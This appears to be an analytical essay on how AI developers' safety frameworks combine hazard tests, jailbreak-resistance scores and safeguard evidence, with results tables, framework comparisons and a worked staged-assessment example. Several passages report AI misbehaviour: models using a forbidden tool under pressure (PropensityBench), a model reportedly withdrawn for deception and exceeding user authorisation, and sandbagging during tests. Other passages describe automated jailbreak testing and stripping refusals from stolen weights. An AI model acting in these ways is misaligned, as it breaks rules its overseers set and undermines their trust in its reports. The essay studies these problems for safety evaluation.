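Each model answered 3,773 four-option questions, and the researchers estimated its knowledge with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. Only 304 of them concern specific hazards. The rest cover the ordinary science someone would need first, so the test is close to a general science test. The models still rank in nearly the same order on the 304 hazard questions alone (ρ = 0.93).

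For resistance, an automated tester held five-round conversations with each model in 298 scenarios, pressing harder when the model refused. Another language model graded each conversation from 0 to 100, where a higher score means that the model gave away less. Finally, each model received 200 open-ended questions. The researchers recorded the share it did not answer, RR, and the average severity of the answers it did give, H, also out of 100. Multiplying the share answered by the severity gives what they call expected harm:

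EH = (1 − RR) × H.

| Model | Biology correct | Chemistry correct | Resistance | Questions not answered | Severity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 62.7% | 76.2 | 3.0% | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 99.6 | 23.0% | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 |
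| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% | 73.7% | 71.0 | 0.5% | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.3 | 0.5% | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 77.1% | 94.4 | 11.0% | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 |

Knowledge rose in every family with more than one model, though not at every step. Resistance trends differed between families. Scores rose from 65.3 to 96.3 in the GPT family and reached 99.6 in the Claude family, but no DeepSeek model scored above 73.3. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical estimated knowledge, so a hazard test alone would not have distinguished them, but their resistance scores are about 30 points apart.

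The severity of the answers barely changed. All 12 models scored within nine points of each other, and the newest model in each family gave slightly more severe answers than the oldest. More than a third of the 200 questions concern chemical safety, so a model that answers nearly all of them is not necessarily helping anyone cause harm.

Across the 12 models, the rank correlation is 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between resistance and severity. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures are distinct. None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but with 12 models a correlation would have to be about 0.57 to reach significance. The 95% interval for knowledge and resistance runs from 0.02 to 0.88, which includes correlations as high as the one between WMDP biology and general capability. Individual pairs of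 models are better evidence that the measures differ. The low correlations with capability that Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks in a larger sample of chat models also support this.

#### Silent filters

Some of Claude's high resistance may come from filters outside the model. The three Claude Opus models returned empty replies in 68–79% of conversation turns, and an empty reply scores nearly full marks. That scoring is reasonable for measuring what a user can get, but it is a poor measure of the model's own resistance. Among conversations with at least one visible reply, Opus 4's score falls from 89.9 to 72.8. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 still score above 98, so they also resist well when replies get through.

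Opus 4.8's ranking by expected harm depends on how empty replies are counted. If they count as safe, its expected harm is 63.9, the third-lowest of the 12 models. If the researchers instead assume that the model would have answered those questions with its usual severity, the figure rises to 77.2, the highest. The first figure describes the service as Anthropic ran it, and the second is closer to what someone might get without the filter.

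Filters may have affected the knowledge scores too. The researchers marked an empty reply as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocked some science questions would lower a model's score even if the model knew the answers. This might help explain why Opus 4.8 scored lower in biology than Opus 4.5, but the researchers did not report how many knowledge questions went unanswered.

The grades are useful only for ranking. Three human experts scored a sample of the same material and agreed closely with each other, but the grading model's resistance scores were 24 points higher than theirs on average. The gap was largest for the conversations the experts considered least safe. A framework that required a resistance score of 90, for example, would need to specify the grader.

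#### What a model chooses to do

In those tests, a user is trying to extract something harmful, whereas *PropensityBench* measures what a model chooses to do when it acts itself. The model gets a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one that the instructions clearly forbid. Both tools would do the job, so the choice does not depend on whether the model has the dangerous skill. But the safe tool always returns an error, and messages about deadlines, money or the model's own replacement become steadily more urgent.

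The average model used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models agreed more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the tool. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the tool's name. When the tool was given a harmless-sounding name but the warnings stayed the same, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

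Because the safe tool never works, a model must either break the rules to finish the task or follow them and fail. The scores therefore describe behaviour in a dilemma that may be rare in ordinary work. The reported correlation of 0.10 between safety and general ability comes from 12 models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6. Still, the test measures something that WMDP cannot, since two models with the same knowledge of virology may behave very differently when following a rule means failing a task.

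#### Three abilities behind eight benchmarks

Averaging safety measures into one score could be misleading because they seem to reflect several different abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and used the 134 models with complete results to look for the abilities behind the scores. A single ability explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context.

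Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Two benchmarks of harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, but both had correlations of about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise its average safety score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. The exact number of abilities is uncertain because one statistical check favoured two over three, but no check favoured one.

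Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace some of the full benchmarks, cutting the cost by at least 97%. That would make it practical to run before-and-after comparisons throughout training. They could also tell from the pattern of answers when a model had followed instructions to act more cautiously than usual during the test. When they had earlier results to compare, they caught at least 94% of such runs. They did not test models trained to hide that they were doing this.

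### Could these metrics replace hazard tests?

Someone who accepts the critics' complaint about hazard tests might want frameworks to use these metrics instead. Unlike a WMDP score, they describe the product people actually use, and a developer can improve them by improving its safeguards. This argument is strong as long as the goal is to find out whether a particular safeguard works.

A framework also has to identify which models need strong safeguards, and resistance scores are not enough for that. GPT-3.5 Turbo has one of the lowest resistance scores in the table and answered every open-ended question, but it got fewer than half of the chemistry questions right, and weak safeguards do not matter much on a model that knows little. Combining the measures into expected harm doesn't fix this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 69.6, which is worse than GPT-5.5's 64.1. The grading rewards complete,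 practical and original answers, but none of its four components is accuracy as such. An inaccurate answer from an old model can therefore be graded almost as severe as an accurate answer from a new one.

Advocates could reply that developers should put strong safeguards on every model and test only whether they hold. That would remove the need for a trigger, but stricter models also refuse more legitimate requests. Developers would still have to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. A filter that fails once in 100 attempts may be fine for a model that could barely help a novice, but unacceptable for one that could guide the novice through making a pathogen. A better reply is that developers should run uplift trials with the safeguards on, which would measure danger and protection together, but those trials are too slow to run on every model.

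A good result may also mean only that the testers did not try very hard. In unlearning research, for example, the knowledge seemed to be gone until other researchers looked for it in other ways. Even if 298 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The calculation also assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the tester.

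Hazard tests have the same problem and much the same remedy. Developers can report how long the testers worked, what access they had and whether they were independent, and can repeat the tests when better attacks appear. Safeguard results probably go out of date faster, though, because attackers keep learning after a model is released and the model's knowledge stays the same.

Developers can also raise these scores without making anyone safer. The FUSE paper warns that a developer could improve its results by tuning refusals or an outside filter while the underlying capability stayed the same. Whether this is cheating depends on the threat, since a filter that reliably blocks dangerous answers protects the public from users of the service even if the model is as capable as before. Blanket refusal is a worse way to raise the score, but a developer cannot hide it if it also has to report how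 often its model refuses harmless requests. Hazard tests are open to similar tricks, since a developer could train a model specifically to fail WMDP's questions. Fresh, unpublished questions help with both kinds of test.

Metrics that respond to safeguards are most seriously limited when a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, because whoever has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without filters. A resistance score of 99 measured on the developer's own service is then almost no evidence of what people can do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues call this the defining challenge for the safety of open models.

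The knowledge measures remain useful when a developer plans to release a model's weights. The developer can report the model's hazard score without refusals, its general score, and the amount of further training needed to bring the knowledge back. The amount of training is the closest thing to a measure of protection for an open model, and it describes the effort an attacker would need. The longest test O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Their filtered models withstood this training, but the expense would not deter a well-funded group that already had the right texts to train on.

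## How frameworks can combine triggers with evidence about safeguards

Developers' frameworks already use both hazard tests and evidence about safeguards, though they connect the two in different ways.

### The developers' rules

Developers revise their safety frameworks often. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework that July, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026.

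| Developer | What starts an assessment | What decides that a model has reached a threshold | Evidence about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Results on general-capability benchmarks, used as leading indicators | A deeper assessment of the particular dangerous capability | Further review and mitigations before release if the risk is high or critical |
| OpenAI | Quick automated tests on each new frontier model | An overall judgment that also draws on expert testing and outside evaluations | A separate safeguards report and, since 2026, safety reviews between stages |
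| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests with alert levels set below the dangerous level | A judgment about the capability once a model sets off an alert | A safety case that company reviewers must accept before general release |
| Anthropic | New models and periodic risk reports | Direct evidence, or comparison with a model Anthropic has already judged | A risk report that considers capabilities, threats and mitigations together |
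| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A biology warning line: 60.5% on WMDP, paired with a minimum refusal rate of 80% | The same two numbers decide whether a model is past the warning line | The refusal rate, which is already part of the line |

Microsoft relies openly on the correlation that critics complain about, but only to decide which models get a closer look.

OpenAI reports on capabilities and safeguards separately. It added the safeguards reports when it revised its framework in 2025. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both kinds of report, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model.

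In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate sections for capabilities and safeguards, and the passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* still rate models as High or Critical.

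OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This is a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI did not lower the corresponding capability levels. The new document's upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely follow the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

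InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed a trigger for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be based on perplexity (how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) combined with other evaluations. At the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises.

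Few triggers could be more closely tied to general capability than perplexity. That is reasonable here, because monitoring also gets harder as general capability grows. The weaknesses are practical. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

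### When refusals cancel out knowledge

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a framework can link risk to safeguards while measuring them separately. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a "key control indicator" is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding threshold. A hazard score can serve as the risk indicator and a refusal rate as one of the control indicators.

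Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning line uses both a hazard test score and a refusal rate, so its effect depends on how it combines them. Suppose a model crosses the line only if it scores above 60.5% on the test and refuses fewer than 80% of harmful requests. A model that scores 62% and refuses 75% would cross the line, but one that scores 85% and refuses 95% would not. Nobody would then have to test the second model further or protect its weights more carefully, even though it is more knowledgeable.

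A simple formula shows why that matters. Let d be the harm a model could do without safeguards, s the share of attempts that its refusals stop, a the share of attempts made through the developer's service, and t the share made with stolen weights, where the thief has removed the refusals. Then

risk = d × [a(1 − s) + t].

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.9 and t is 0.1. A model with d = 1 that refuses 80% of attempts has a risk of 0.28. A model with d = 10 that refuses every attempt has a risk of 1.0, more than three times as high, all of it from stolen weights. Whenever theft is possible, a sufficiently dangerous model will be riskier than a weak one, however well it refuses.

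An 80% refusal rate also gives little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, someone who rephrases a request ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. At a refusal rate of 95%, the chance is still 40%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations.

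A combined rule also gives developers a bad incentive. Training a model to refuse more is much cheaper than securing its weights or running a trial, so a developer nearing the threshold could avoid the warning by adding refusals.

Frameworks would do better to base the level of protection a model needs on its hazard score alone, and to count refusals only as evidence that the protection is adequate. Triggering on either a high hazard score or a low refusal rate would also stop refusals from offsetting hazardous knowledge, but it would flag weak models that know little and often fail to refuse harmful requests.

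### Safety cases

A safety case combines hazard test results and evidence about safeguards in a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model lacks dangerous capabilities; in a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them; and in an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Hazard tests support inability arguments. Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, it has to rely on control or alignment, and a hazard score is almost no evidence for either. A developer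 can therefore use a hazard test that tracks general capability to decide when to stop relying on an inability argument and start gathering evidence for control or alignment.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of evidence for a control argument. It compares versions of one model with different safeguards switched on, including one with no biological safeguards and one missing only the classifiers that screen conversations from outside the model. Biological capability showed no distinct jump over earlier models. But with the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

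Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing the finished product would not have revealed the problem. A hazard score would not have revealed it either. The failure mattered because OpenAI relies on several layers of protection in case one fails, and one of them was barely working.

Alignment evidence can stop a release on its own. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more often went beyond what users had authorised. Biology and hacking tests would not have given OpenAI a reason to hold it back.

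OpenAI does not yet claim to have full safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines include tests of whether models recognise when they are being evaluated, attempts to break the containment, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not to deployment.

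thezvi thinks the full list would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. Another is the definition of an incident, which in thezvi's view should include any attempt at misbehaviour, even one that the safeguards stop.

By November OpenAI had extended the approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and before it is released to the public. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. This is the right question because a model that is acceptable in a sealed environment can be unacceptable on the open internet.

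### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The fullest independent assessment of these rules is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve.

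| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Even if companies copied the best of one another's work, they would still be weakest in the area that includes thresholds. Copying could greatly improve their governance, but it would help much less with thresholds, because nobody has written good ones.

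Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, a developer cannot show that a cut-off is in the right place or that the safeguards behind it are strong enough. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Several also judged risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry.

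Stelling and colleagues scored whether the documents contained commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them, so a company with careful practices and a short document would score low. The benchmark also came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the assessment. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment. But the finding about vague thresholds does not depend much on the scoring, because readers can check the wording themselves.

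None of the European Union's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specifies a hazard score at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires the most. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities and explain why the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but they choose the tiers and decide how much risk to accept. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds and mitigations but does not set either. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and lets them choose the levels in it.

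### One model from first test to release

A staged design would use each kind of measure for a different purpose. METR's template for smaller developers has a similar order, with "pre-hazard" thresholds between the general capability threshold and the hazardous ones. The version below adds residuals and safeguard tests.

| Measure | Decision it can change | Decision it should not change |
|---|---|---|
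| Quick hazard test | Whether to begin a full assessment and start preparing safeguards | Whether a flagged model counts as over the threshold |
| Residual | Whether to trust a hazard score or test again | Whether the model needs safeguards |
| Harder tests and expert review | Whether to treat the model as over the threshold | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Uplift trial | Whether to keep, tighten or relax safeguards, and where to put future cut-offs | Whether to prepare safeguards in the first place |
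| Safeguard tests | Whether to release the model, and in what form | How dangerous the model would be without safeguards |

Suppose a developer has just trained Model D and plans to offer it as an online service. The developer's quick virology test has a cut-off of 60%, well below the level at which the developer thinks danger begins. The developer predicts a score of 70% from Model D's general capability, with a typical scatter of 4.8 points.

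Model D scores only 58%, which would not trigger the full assessment on its own. But the score is 12 points below the trend, two and a half times the usual scatter, and fewer than one model in 100 would fall that far below by chance. The developer investigates and finds that the model refused many questions, which the test counted as wrong answers. A version without refusal training scores 69%, so the developer begins the full assessment.

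If the developer had found no explanation, it could have borrowed a rule from OpenAI's framework. When a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

After Model D scores 69%, the developer tightens security around the weights and starts adapting its filters. The score does not show that the model is dangerous, but both measures take time. The developer also begins two weeks of harder tests, in which the model troubleshoots long laboratory procedures and experts grade its advice. Before these tests, the developer estimates a 20% probability that Model D is over the threshold. Its policy is to treat a model as over the threshold whenever that probability exceeds 5%.

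| Result of the harder tests | Share of models over the threshold that get it | Share of models below the threshold that get it | Probability that Model D is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 55% | 45% | 23% |
| High | 40% | 5% | 67% |

Model D gets a middle result, which hardly changes the probability, and the developer treats the model as over the threshold. The tests were still worth running because a low result would have cleared the model.

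The developer also commissions an uplift trial, with results due several months after release. Suppose the threshold means tripling a novice's odds of success in the laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large. If a trial with the same power and a 5% rate of false alarms found no effect, the probability that Model D meets the threshold would fall from 23% to 8%, and the safeguards would have to stay. If a larger trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect found none, the probability would fall to about 3%, and the developer could relax them. The developer can do this calculation before paying for either trial, and only the larger one is worth paying for if the purpose is to find out whether the safeguards are unnecessary.

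Release now depends on the safeguards. Outside testers find that the complete service blocks everything they try, but that the model complies with most requests once they switch off the filters around it. The developer retrains the model to refuse. When the testers try again, the model and the filters each block their requests, so the developer releases the service.

The same evidence would not justify publishing Model D's weights, because neither layer of safeguards would remain effective once the weights were public. The developer would first have to remove the hazardous knowledge and show that it is hard to restore, or wait for a trial with strong enough evidence that the model is safe to release.

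### Cost, delay and discretion

Testing in stages is meant to save money, because only models that cross one cut-off go on to the next. The savings come from smaller models, which a quick test can still clear. Every leading model now crosses the early biology cut-offs, so its developer has to pay for the full assessment each time.

Safeguards also use resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer that applied such monitoring to every model, whatever its hazard score, would use that much even on models that posed little risk. This is a good argument for keeping a trigger, even a fairly crude one.

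Delay is a more serious objection for companies in a race. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. But testing safeguards doesn't have to take long. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. That was enough time to find a fault and check the repair, but not to run an uplift trial, which is why the trial in Model D's case can only change decisions after release.

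A careful developer may still fall behind one that skips the stages. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that companies that take more precautions are not put at a disadvantage. In its proposal, OpenAI does not specify who would enforce these standards.

The hardest objection to answer is that the company that wants to release the model makes all the judgments in a staged design, including the initial 20%, the 5% limit, the grading of the harder tests and the standard for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees them.

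Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not describe the safeguards that a Critical model needs, but it commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified them. OpenAI specified the cybersecurity safeguards in the same announcement that rated Astra Critical, two days before release began. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI published the standard after it had finished the model that needed to meet it.

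California law may make this worse. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the penalty gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

Some discretion is useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over problems outside its biological and cyber thresholds, and a company that followed only its written triggers might have released it. Letting a company be stricter than its rules does little harm, but letting it be more lenient is a problem, which outside scrutiny can help limit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems.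 However, their assignments concern alignment and monitoring, and OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold.

Developers could also commit to how they will interpret results before seeing any. If Model D's developer had published its 5% limit and the table of possible outcomes before the harder tests began, outsiders could have worked out for themselves that a middle result called for safeguards. The developer could still have changed its mind, but it would have had to explain publicly which number it no longer believed.
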